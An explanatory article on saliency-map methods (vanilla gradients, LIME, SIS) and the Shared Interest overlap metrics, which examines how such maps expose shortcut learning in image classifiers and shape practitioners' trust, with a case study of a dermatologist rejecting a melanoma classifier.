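# How saliency analyses lead practitioners to trust or distrust a model

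## Saliency maps and what it means to trust a model

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that mattered most to a machine-learning model's output. It is usually a heatmap laid over a photograph or highlighting on the words of a text. Doctors, engineers and others who must decide whether a model is fit for use look at these maps because a good test score is weaker evidence than it seems.

Developers usually hold back part of their labelled data, train the model on the rest, and count how often it gets the held-back examples right. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94% of the held-back posts right. When Ribeiro and colleagues analysed single predictions, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to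 do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-back posts came from the same collection, so these words also raised the classifier's measured accuracy.

A feature like "Posting" is a shortcut, or spurious signal, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. A small network was trained on images that showed stars only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. It easily classified new images with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learnt position rather than shape. The first test could not reveal this, since both rules give the right answer on every image in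 it. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from some hospitals and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learnt to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Data from a new hospital would expose such a rule, but the person deciding whether to trust the model may not have that data. A saliency map offers another way to detect the rule, by showing the evidence the model used.

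### One photograph, three ways to score it

In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) trained a model to label photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Trained on images from a public melanoma challenge, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.822 (the average of its accuracy on each of the two classes). A saliency method scores how important each input feature, here each pixel or patch of pixels, was to the model's output. The scores for one photograph make up its saliency map. The photograph also comes with a ground-truth annotation, which is the part of the input that people marked as relevant to the correct answer. Here, it is an outline of the lesion. The outline shows where the lesion is, but not which part of it a dermatologist would need to see or whether the surrounding skin matters. To measure how much the map and outline overlap, Boggust and colleagues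 converted the scores into a region by keeping the five patches that most raised the model's score.

The method now known as vanilla gradients is the oldest and simplest of the three that matter here. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to measure how much the score for a class would change if one pixel changed very slightly. Close to a given image, a network behaves roughly like a linear function with one weight per pixel, and that weight is the derivative of the class score with respect to the pixel. The method draws the absolute value of each derivative as brightness, and a single backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives. The maps tend to be noisy, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes, and they can miss inputs that affected the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for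 Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the method gives x no importance, although x alone moved the output from 0 to 1. In the same way, a patch of pigment that has already pushed the malignant score as high as it will go can appear dark on the map.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, needs no access to the model's internals. It cuts the photograph into super-pixels (connected patches of similar pixels), greys out a random selection of them, runs the model on the altered picture and records the output. It repeats this many times, 1,000 per image in the melanoma example. Then it fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which patches were visible, with altered pictures counting more the closer they are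 to the original. The weights of this linear model are the saliency scores. A large positive weight means that the malignant score tended to be higher when that patch was visible. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no set of patches can explain some predictions, such as those of a model that labels sepia-toned images as retro. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Saliency Cards* that two runs on the same photograph can give noticeably different maps, because LIME picks its alterations at random.

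In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) describe Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), a method for finding small parts of a photograph that are enough for the model to reach the same decision. They first fix a threshold for the model's output, such as 0.85. The procedure then masks features one at a time by replacing each with its average value in the data, always choosing the feature whose removal lowers the output least. Once every feature is masked, it restores them in reverse order, last removed first, until the output passes the threshold again. The restored features form one sufficient subset. The procedure then masks that subset and searches the remaining features for another, so a single input can have several separate subsets, each enough on its own. Removing any single feature from a subset drops the output below the threshold, but a smaller subset may still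 exist, because searching every combination of features is infeasible. Even without that exhaustive search, the procedure takes a lot of computation, since the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features.

A bright spot in an SIS map means something different from a bright spot in a vanilla gradient map. Suppose either half of a lesion would be enough for a confident "malignant" prediction. SIS could return the two halves as two subsets, while vanilla gradients might show almost nothing in either half, because a small change to one would barely move the score. A viewer who reads both maps as "where the model looked" will think they contradict each other.

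### When a map looks wrong

If a ruler lies beside the lesion in the photograph, and rulers appeared mostly with malignant lesions in the training data, the model may have learnt to use the lesion or the ruler. The saliency map may highlight either one, whether or not the model used it.

| | The model used the lesion | The model used the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| **The map highlights the lesion** | aligned and faithful | aligned but unfaithful |
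| **The map highlights the ruler** | unaligned and unfaithful | unaligned but faithful |

Alignment is how closely the features in a saliency map match those a person would use. Faithfulness is how accurately the map reflects what the model relied on. A viewer can see whether a map is aligned, but she needs to know whether it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the attached explanation shows how the model made the prediction.

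The bottom row is also ambiguous, because if the map highlights the ruler, either the model or the map is bad. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between a faulty model, a faulty saliency method and the side effects of altering the input.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell three types of brain tumour apart in real scans. They drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network and so gives a coarse map. On pituitary tumours the networks were right more than 94% of the time, but the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the radiologists' outline of the tumour in fewer than 13% of the images. The experiment does not show whether the networks used something other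 than the tumour or the coarse heatmap put the evidence in the wrong place. The first is quite possible, because earlier work had shown that cues outside the tumour, such as the choice of slice, predict the tumour type in this dataset.

A saliency map that faithfully highlights an unexpected region doesn't necessarily show that the model is using a shortcut. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which pixels on the leaf also score highly, and a leaf is some evidence for a butterfly. Geirhos and colleagues add that in medicine people may want a model to improve on human judgement, so it can't always use the same features as humans. It takes knowledge of the subject to tell that the skin around a lesion might carry real information but a ruler doesn't.

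*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test of faithfulness that doesn't rely on how a map looks. The test replaces the model's learnt weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. If the map hardly changes, it cannot have depended on what the model learnt. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, failed this test, according to the summary in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). But when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) redesigned the tasks to control for confounding factors, guided backpropagation and vanilla gradients both passed.

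Another approach is to delete the most highlighted regions first and measure how fast the model's confidence falls. The result depends on how the regions are deleted. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tried two ways on a classifier of breast MRI scans. When they painted patches black, the average confidence during deletion was between 0.346 and 0.358 for every method they compared and 0.355 for random order, so the maps looked no better than chance. When they instead removed the patches from the network's internal calculation, with the same model and maps, random order gave 0.512 and the best methods 0.336.

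Better alignment does not seem to be evidence of better faithfulness. Akter and colleagues compared their ordinary network with one whose training encouraged heatmaps to stay consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The share of the heatmap's total brightness inside the tumour was 11% for the ordinary network and 18% for the other, but the second network's heatmaps did better on one faithfulness test, worse on another and the same on the third. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. That is sensible, but it does little to help a practitioner judge a single heatmap.

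### Adopting a model and following it

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model from trusting a prediction, but studies of saliency maps often conflate the two. The trust that matters for adoption is a person's judgement that a model is reliable enough to use or recommend, whereas reliance means following its output in a particular decision. A dermatologist who trusts a melanoma classifier may still overrule it for a particular patient, and she may follow one she doesn't trust because the clinic is full and she is tired.

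*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) shows how confusion arises by comparing two experiments that both claimed to measure trust. In one, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and counted how often they went along with the machine. People did so more often when they were given heatmaps or example-based explanations. In the other, Cheng and colleagues explained a university admissions algorithm to people and gave them a questionnaire. The explanations made no difference to the trust they reported. These results don't contradict each other, because the first experiment measured behaviour and the second measured an attitude.

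Researchers measure attitudes through interviews and ratings. Interviews give the fullest account of why someone changed her mind, but they take a lot of work. Ratings are quicker. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked doctors and students to choose one of five options, from "recommend the model" to "reject the model", and scored the answers from +2 to −2. To measure reliance, researchers can ask a participant for her own answer, show her the model's, and see how far she moves towards it. This reveals little about someone who agreed with the model from the start, because her answer can't move any closer. Measures of attitude and reliance often give different results, as the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found across several studies, so a rating is weak evidence of what the same person would do at work.

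More trust is not in itself a good result. Trust is justified when it rises and falls with the model's actual reliability. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers and found "appropriate", "calibrated", "warranted" and "justified" trust used in overlapping and sometimes conflicting senses. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), who prefer "warranted", propose a usable test in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which is to measure people's trust before and after making the model worse or better. If someone trusts a model because its interface is polished, her trust won't change when the model deteriorates, which shows that it was unwarranted even if the model was good to begin with.

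Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that an experiment showing that explanations raised trust means little unless the researchers knew how good the model was, and that a good explanation of a poor model should lower trust. An interview with one practitioner about one model can't meet that standard, because it doesn't vary the model. The interviewer can at most check whether the reason the practitioner gives for changing her mind is true of the model.

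Jacovi, Miller and colleagues set two conditions for trust that rests on a model's reasoning. The person must understand how the model actually reasons, and that reasoning must match her idea of how the task should be done. A saliency map can help with the first condition only if it is faithful, and alignment bears on the second. A map that is aligned but not faithful would raise her trust in the model that relied on rulers just as much as in the one that had learnt to recognise melanoma.

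## How Shared Interest compares a saliency map with a human annotation

A test set may hold thousands of examples, each with its own saliency map. Reading them all takes too long, so analysts usually read a few, which can give a biased picture of the model. A single map does not show how typical it is. Boggust and colleagues designed Shared Interest to address this. It scores how well each map overlaps the ground-truth annotation for the same input, so an analyst can sort the whole test set, start with the worst matches and count how often a fault occurs.

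Boggust and colleagues first presented the idea in 2020 as a way to rank images, and demonstrated it on a widely used image classifier and a melanoma model. By 2022 it had three scores, eight named patterns and an interface. The interface draws the annotation in yellow and the salient region in orange, next to the label, prediction and scores. Users can filter the examples by any of these. A dermatologist and a machine-learning researcher each tried it on a model from their own field.

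### Three measures of overlap

Let G be the set of pixels inside the annotation and S the set of pixels that the saliency map marks as important. For text, the sets contain words. G∩S is the set of pixels in both, G∪S is the set of pixels in at least one, and the bars mean "the number of pixels in". The scores are:

- intersection over union: IoU = |G∩S| / |G∪S|
- ground truth coverage: GTC = |G∩S| / |G|
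- saliency coverage: SC = |G∩S| / |S|

All three scores run from 0 to 1. GTC is the share of the annotation that the map highlights, and SC is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the annotation. Suppose a lesion's outline encloses 400 pixels. Three possible maps would score as follows.

| Map | Pixels in S | Pixels in both | IoU | GTC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly matches the lesion | 500 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
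| Covers the lesion and much of the skin | 1,000 | 380 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Covers one part of the lesion | 100 | 95 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

IoU alone would rank the last two maps as poor matches without showing that they fail in opposite ways. GTC and SC show the difference. In fact they determine IoU completely, because the union has |G| + |S| − |G∩S| pixels, and dividing that by |G∩S| gives

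1/IoU = 1/GTC + 1/SC − 1.

For the first map, 1/IoU = 1/0.75 + 1/0.60 − 1 = 2, so IoU is 0.50. Under this formula, IoU can never be higher than the lower of the other two scores.

### The eight patterns

Boggust and colleagues combined the scores with whether the prediction was right to define eight patterns. Most of their image examples come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in which a box marks the labelled object. Their text examples come from a model that read beer reviews and predicted the reviewer's rating of the aroma on a scale from 0 to 1. For these reviews, the annotation is the set of words about aroma, and a prediction within 0.05 of the true rating counts as right.

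| Pattern | Prediction | Scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | right | high IoU | "Trailer truck", from almost every pixel in the truck's box |
| Sufficient subset | right | high SC, low GTC | "Tractor", mainly from a tyre |
| Sufficient context | right | low IoU | "Snowmobile", from a helmet |
| Context dependent | right | high GTC, low SC | "Streetcar", from the streetcar and the tracks |
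| Confuser | wrong | high IoU | "Motor scooter", for a photograph with the label "moped" |
| Insufficient subset | wrong | high SC, low GTC | An aroma rating of 0.3 from "vague" and "odor", when the reviewer gave 0.6 and also praised the hops |
| Distractor | wrong | low IoU | "Church", from a church behind a moped |
| Context confusion | wrong | high GTC, low SC | "Harvester", from a trailer truck and the field next to it |

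Patterns among correct predictions are the most useful for finding shortcuts that don't show up in a test score. The snowmobile classifier labels the helmet photograph correctly, but it might fail on a snowmobile with no rider. Some wrong predictions reveal faults in the data instead. Mopeds and motor scooters are hard to tell apart, and the photograph of the moped and the church has only one label for two objects.

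But the names of the patterns can mislead. In one photograph, two whippets sit in a shopping cart. The label is "shopping cart", but the model predicted "whippet" and the map highlighted the dogs' faces. Boggust and colleagues class this as an "insufficient subset", a name that suggests the model used too little of the cart, when it used the dogs. The map presumably had a high SC because the dogs' faces were inside the box around the cart.

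The definitions also overlap. A sufficient subset has low GTC, and IoU can't exceed GTC, so its IoU is low too. It therefore also fits the definition of sufficient context, unless the cut-off for low IoU is stricter than the cut-off for low GTC. The same argument applies to context-dependent predictions, and among the wrong predictions, both insufficient subsets and context confusions can count as distractors. The overlap matters when someone wants to know how often a model ignored the object, because recognising a tractor by its tyre is much less worrying than recognising a snowmobile by a helmet. Setting the cut-off for low IoU close to zero removes most of the double counting. The definitions also leave gaps. The first map in the worked example, with scores of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.60, may fit no pattern.

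Boggust and colleagues advise analysts to set the cutoffs for "high" and "low" scores based on how the scores are distributed, which makes the labels relative. If an analyst counts the top quarter of IoU scores as high, a quarter of the maps will have high IoU however badly the model behaves.

### Turning a heatmap into a region

The formulas require S to be a definite set, but most saliency methods give every pixel a continuous score. SIS already outputs a set. For the other methods, Boggust and colleagues had to choose a cut-off. With vanilla gradients, they kept the pixels that scored more than one standard deviation above the mean, so the size of the region could vary from image to image. With LIME, they kept the top five patches, as in the melanoma example. For the beer reviews, they added words until those alone were enough for a confident prediction.

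If the most salient pixels lie inside the annotation, a stricter cut-off raises SC and lowers GTC and IoU. This can move the same map from "context dependent" to "sufficient subset" without any change in the model.

Keeping a fixed number of patches is a particular problem for small objects. If an annotation covers 5% of a photograph and LIME's five patches cover 15%, at most a third of the patches' area can lie inside the annotation, so SC cannot exceed 0.33. A model that used only a small lesion would then appear to depend on the surrounding skin. If the lesion covered 60% of the photograph, the same patches would limit GTC to 0.25, and a model that used the whole lesion would appear to have used only part of it. These limits follow from the formulas, and the effect on the melanoma photographs would depend on how much the lesions and patches varied in size. More generally, Boggust and colleagues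 recommend cut-offs based on size only where the annotations are all about equally large, as in normalised medical images.

Shared Interest recommends comparing scores only when they come from the same saliency method and the same way of choosing the cut-off. Vanilla gradients tend to produce scattered specks, while Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs, which usually overlap an annotation better.

In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023) scored four image classifiers using 100 ImageNet photographs on which people had marked the regions that mattered to them. They used two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI; XRAI scores whole regions of an image. Two of the classifiers, ResNet-101 and EfficientNet B6, are convolutional networks, the older design. The other two, Swin and CaiT, are transformers, which split the image into patches and learn how much each patch should influence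 the others.

| Model | Mean IoU with XRAI | Mean IoU with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0.079 | 0.264 |
| CaiT | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| EfficientNet B6 | 0.221 | 0.189 |

Swin ranked as the least human-like model under XRAI and the most human-like under Grad-CAM. Morrison and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks align better with people than transformers do under XRAI, and that transformers align better under Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM conclusion is too strong, because CaiT, also a transformer, came last and Swin's lead over ResNet-101 was not statistically significant. Still, the experiment shows that a model's rank can depend heavily on the saliency method.

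### One score for a whole model

*Shared Interest* (2022) uses the scores mainly to help people find examples worth reading. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) instead averages the IoU over a whole dataset so that developers can report it alongside accuracy. It also records how often the single most salient pixel falls inside the annotation, a test known as the Pointing Game.

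To see whether the averages would expose a shortcut, the researchers added a small coloured square to the corner of each image of a handwritten digit. During training, the colour always matched the digit for one network and was random for the other. On test images where the colour still matched, the first network got 99.6% right and the second 98.1%, so the network with the shortcut was more accurate. Its average IoU with the digit was only 0.087, compared with 0.294 for the second network, and its most salient pixel lay on the digit in 4.8% of images, compared with 69.9%. When the researchers randomised the colours in the test images, the first network's accuracy fell to 46.1%, which confirms that it had relied on the square.

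A repeat of the comparison used photographs of faces, and the task was to detect a smile. One network was trained on a set in which most people with black hair were smiling and most people with blond hair were not, and the other on a balanced set. The first network was slightly more accurate on test photographs with a similar imbalance (93.6% against 91.8%), but its most salient pixel was never in the mouth.

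The averages revealed both shortcuts without anyone having to read the heatmaps or guess what the shortcut was. But both shortcuts lay outside the annotated region, and each time the researchers had a network without the shortcut for comparison. A developer with only one model would find the average harder to interpret, because even the smile detector trained on balanced photographs had its most salient pixel in the mouth only 26.3% of the time.

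In a further experiment, Bang and colleagues trained three networks on the balanced photographs, and all three reached 92% or 93% accuracy. The most salient pixel was in the mouth in 84% of the photographs for one network, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which used the nose more. The third network would look almost as bad as the one that had learnt hair colour if its saliency maps were compared only with an outline of the mouth. Using an outline of the skin would risk the opposite mistake of making a bad network look good. All three networks had their most salient pixel on the skin in more than 99% of photographs, probably because skin covers so much of a face.

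Bang and colleagues also scored 195 ImageNet models. IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with vanilla gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks under vanilla gradients, partly because their maps are made of rectangular blocks, so scores are not comparable across all designs even when the saliency method is the same. Some models were accurate but poorly aligned, or well aligned but inaccurate. The researchers suggest that a model can rely on a shortcut inside the object, such as recognising apples only by their red colour. They found no correlation between a model's alignment and how well it adapted to a new set of images after seeing one example of each class. The new images were small and simple, so this is weak evidence about generalisation, but it does not support the idea that models with higher scores perform better on new data.

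### Limits of the annotations and the maps

Like the lesion outlines, many annotations mark the object rather than the features a person would use to recognise it, as Boggust and colleagues acknowledge. A person may need only a dog's face to identify a dog, but may need to see the rink to recognise a small black disc as a hockey puck. A low score in either case could simply mean that the annotator drew the wrong region.

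Annotations are also expensive. Research datasets often include them, but data from practice rarely do. Boggust and colleagues think the expense is justified for important uses, and suggest annotating a few examples for exploration and a whole dataset before deploying a model on a critical task. Where human annotations are missing, Bang and colleagues propose using other models to draw the regions. This would be cheaper, but the result would depend on the accuracy of a second model.

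Finally, they acknowledge that the scores inherit any faults in the saliency method. Boggust made the same point in MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?*. The paper treats the faithfulness of saliency maps as a separate research problem, since even perfectly faithful maps would be tedious to read one at a time. That division is reasonable for research, but a person deciding whether to trust a model needs both problems solved. Bang and colleagues argue that averaging over many predictions makes up for occasional errors in the maps, but averaging wouldn't help with a method that regularly puts the evidence in the wrong place. In the brain-tumour heatmaps, the brightest point usually fell outside the tumour. If those heatmaps also had low IoU, Shared Interest would class many correct predictions as "sufficient context", whether the fault lay in the network or in Grad-CAM.

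### Brushing part of a photograph

Shared Interest can also work on a single photograph with no existing annotation. The user brushes over part of the photograph, and the probing interface treats the brushed area as G. A saliency map normally shows what supported the predicted class, but here Boggust and colleagues compute a map for every class the model can predict, which is 1,000 for an ImageNet model. The interface scores the brushed area against each map and lists the classes whose maps overlap it best.

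Boggust and colleagues demonstrate this on a photograph of an otterhound with a person in a hat. Brushing the dog's face and body returned three dog breeds, though not otterhound. Brushing only the head or only the snout also returned dog breeds. Brushing the hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet", and brushing part of a stone wall returned classes such as "cliff". The model had no class for hands, but brushing the person's hand returned "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar". They suggest that hands often appear in photographs of these objects, and that someone should check whether the model relies too much on hands.

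The researchers call this "what if" analysis, but only the annotation changes, and the model is given the same photograph each time. The interface also always returns its best matches, even if they are poor. The result for the hand is therefore a reason to run a test, such as covering the hands in photographs of cleavers and seeing whether the prediction changes. Unlike the other two case studies, this one had no outside user. The researchers chose and brushed the photograph themselves, so it gives no evidence about how probing would affect a practitioner's trust.

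### From outlines to concepts

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024), a later method from the same group, compares a model's uncertainty with a graph of human concepts instead of comparing saliency maps with outlines. In the graph, specific concepts such as kinds of tree sit beneath general ones such as "tree". The idea is that a model that has learnt human categories should confuse things that people consider similar.

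The method assigns the model's probability for each answer to the matching concept, then adds up the probabilities at each higher level. Suppose a classifier gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If all three are kinds of tree, "tree" receives the full 1.0, and the model is unsure only about the kind. If they are an elephant, a mushroom and something unrelated to either, the uncertainty remains at the higher level.

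Abstraction match measures this as the average reduction in entropy, over a set of examples, from moving up a level. Entropy is H = −Σ v log v, where v is the probability on each concept at a given level. It is zero when all the probability is on one concept and grows as the probability spreads out. In the example, entropy starts at 0.95, using natural logarithms. Moving up a level reduces it to 0 for the trees and leaves it at 0.95 for the unrelated answers. Two other measures record which pairs of concepts the model tends to confuse and how often it prefers answers from one part of the graph over another.

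The researchers applied this to an image classifier that was right on 67.7% of its test images. For photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, the general concept "people" resolved 74% of the uncertainty, so many of these confusions would be harmless to someone who only needed to detect people. But in about half of all its errors, the model had spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts.

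Like a badly drawn outline, a concept graph can be a poor standard for judging a model. The classifier's predictions were sometimes split between shark, whale and dolphin. Under the graph, this is a serious confusion because sharks are grouped with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. But the three animals look much alike in a small, blurry photograph. The researchers suggest that a user who cares only about appearance could redraw the graph.

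They also interviewed seven experts who tried the method. One language-model researcher was surprised to find that a model often confused lawyers with painters. Four medical coding specialists used the method to check the labels in a hospital dataset, and worried that too many codes were for "unspecified" conditions. Both findings gave the experts something specific to investigate, but the study did not compare the method with saliency maps or any other technique.

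Abstraction Alignment removes the need for faithful heatmaps and for an annotation on every image, but it requires a suitable concept graph, which many fields don't have. It also can't show which part of an image the model used. The researchers acknowledge that, because the method works from the model's uncertainty, it reveals little when the model is confident and correct. A melanoma classifier that had learnt to rely on rulers could be confident and correct on test photographs where rulers still accompanied malignant lesions.

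## A dermatologist decides to discard a melanoma classifier

Boggust and colleagues tried Shared Interest with a dermatologist who wanted to know whether to trust a melanoma classifier to help with diagnosis. The dermatologist thought doctors must be able to evaluate for themselves how such a model works. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.822, which was not alarming.

The classifier was a ResNet50, a standard image network, which the researchers trained from random weights for four epochs (passes through the training images). *Skin Lesion Analysis toward Melanoma Detection* (Gutman, Codella and colleagues, 2016) describes the challenge that supplied the photographs. There were 900 images for training and 379 for testing, and experts had traced the edge of each lesion by hand. Gutman and colleagues report that 30.3% of the lesions were malignant, but *A Survey on Deep Learning for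 Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) reports that melanomas made up 19% of the training images and 20% of the test images, which fits the challenge's published results better. A model that called every lesion benign would therefore be right about 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5.

The top challenge entry correctly classified 50.7% of the malignant lesions and 94.1% of the benign ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.724. The dermatologist's model therefore looked good, but the comparison is loose. The challenge ranked entries by another measure, and Boggust and colleagues scored their model on validation images because the test set was not public.

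### Thirty minutes with the maps

The session lasted half an hour. The researchers used the eight patterns as an outline and showed LIME maps from each, while the dermatologist commented and suggested what to look at next. The researchers asked open questions, such as how the dermatologist felt about the model after seeing these examples.

The dermatologist's trust in the classifier rose at first. In the "human aligned" examples, the model had correctly identified malignant lesions and the saliency maps highlighted the lesions themselves. The dermatologist agreed with these predictions and said that "obviously it does a pretty good job."

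In the "context dependent" examples, the maps covered the lesion and some of the skin around it. The dermatologist found these images especially interesting because cancerous cells can lie beyond the pigmented edge, so the model might have been picking up subtle changes that doctors miss. In the "sufficient subset" examples, the dermatologist agreed with the predictions but worried that the model was ignoring parts of the lesion, especially parts with features that suggested cancer.

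The dermatologist then looked at the "sufficient context" and "distractor" patterns, in which the map and the outline barely overlap. These maps highlighted skin far from the lesion, or artefacts introduced by taking the picture. The model had correctly classified many of these lesions as benign. The dermatologist could tolerate a few such images, but there were many. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" and no longer trusted it, even on the images where it had seemed to do well.

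The dermatologist decided to discard the classifier because these images came up so often. A single odd map could come from an unusual photograph, a careless outline or an unlucky run of LIME, so it is reasonable to disregard it. A recurring fault is harder to attribute to chance. However, a saliency method that regularly misplaces the evidence would produce the same repetition, and the number of images in "sufficient context" also depends on the cut-offs and on LIME's fixed five patches. Boggust and colleagues don't say how many such images the dermatologist saw, or how many would have been acceptable.

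The dermatologist also found highlighted skin outside the lesion intriguing in one pattern and damning in another. This was somewhat reasonable, because in the first pattern the map also covered the lesion, and there was a medical reason to look just past its edge. But the dermatologist supplied that reason, and the map could not confirm that the model used it. A map shows which area affected the output, and it would look the same whether the model had found early signs of cancer there or learnt to recognise the lighting of a particular clinic.

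### What a network can learn from the skin

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested how well a network could classify lesions that were hidden in the images. They trained and tested networks on images with everything inside the lesion's outline blacked out. In a second version, they covered the lesion with a black rectangle, which also hid the shape of its border. In a third, they enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels, in 299-by-299 images, to hide the lesion's size as well.

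They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen malignant image higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 50%. A follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), reports AUCs for images from the same archive as the dermatologist's. The AUC was 86.3% with the whole image, 77.3% with the lesion blacked out, 77.1% with the rectangle and 71.1% with the large rectangle.

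For most lesions the large rectangle also covers the skin nearby, so cancer cells just beyond the visible edge are an unlikely explanation for the last figure. Bissoto and colleagues think the networks had learnt traces of how the photographs were taken. This doesn't prove that the dermatologist misread the "context dependent" maps. A network given the lesion may not need such traces, and the 2020 paper acknowledges that nearby skin might hold legitimate information. But in these datasets skin can also predict the diagnosis for non-medical reasons, and the dermatologist had no way to tell which kind of reason lay behind a map.

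To find the cause, the 2020 team marked seven kinds of artefact by hand in 2,594 images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. None of them correlated strongly with malignancy. The network may have combined several weak clues, but Bissoto and colleagues think the more probable cause is differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. If so, a dermatologist who looks for rulers and patches on a heatmap will miss part of the problem.

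Artefacts also differ in which way they push a prediction. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions a classifier that reclassified several harmless moles as melanoma because of surgical pen marks beside them.

### Removing and inserting coloured patches

According to Boggust and colleagues, the artefacts that troubled the dermatologist occurred only in benign images. The coloured patches fit that description well. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) found them in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones in a large collection from the archive. A model trained on such data can learn to treat a patch as evidence that an image is benign.

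Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, measured how much a classifier depended on this rule. They trained VGG16, another standard network, on about 17,400 images. When they used a second network to paint artificial skin over the patches in benign test images, the classifier's estimated probability of cancer rose for 99.7% of the images. They also pasted patches into 361 images of malignant lesions, taking care not to cover the lesions. To correct the problem, they painted over the patches in the training images too and trained a new classifier.

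| Change to the test image | Predictions that flipped, original classifier | Predictions that flipped, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from a benign image | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Patch inserted into a malignant image | 69.5% | 33.5% |

Inserting the patches reduced the share of malignant lesions that the original classifier caught from 88.6% to 19.1%. To check whether the patches had only hidden something important, Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over the same areas instead. The large drop disappeared, so the patches themselves had caused it.

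Other networks behave similarly. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) gradually blended patches into melanoma images and measured how far the output moved at each step. They compared four network designs, training each once on data in which half the harmless moles had patches and once on data without any. All four reacted much more strongly after training with patches. The output of ResNet18, a smaller relative of the dermatologist's model, moved by an average of 0.00531 per step after training with patches, compared with 0.00061 after training without them. The average prediction of the version trained with patches switched from melanoma to healthy. Researchers still use the problem as a test case. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026),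 an uncorrected model scored 87.5% on samples with patches and 61.5% on clean ones.

### Was the dermatologist right?

These experiments make the dermatologist's suspicion credible, but nobody ran them on the model used in the session. It is also unclear how many patches appeared in that model's training images, because Boggust and colleagues name the 2016 challenge when describing the training but cite later releases from the archive when describing the session.

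A highlighted patch doesn't prove that the prediction depended on it. In Nauta and colleagues' experiment, nearly four in five benign images kept their "benign" prediction after the patch was removed. The maps can also be puzzling. *Patchnet* (2017) reports that Grad-CAM marked coloured bandages on two benign images as evidence of malignancy, which is the opposite of what a network should learn if the bandages appear only beside benign lesions.

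Still, given what the dermatologist knew, refusing to use the model was a sound decision. Clinics photograph lesions before diagnosing them, so a patch could well appear next to a melanoma, and the model would then probably miss the cancer. A good score on images from the same archive doesn't rule out this error, because none of the melanomas in the archive have patches.

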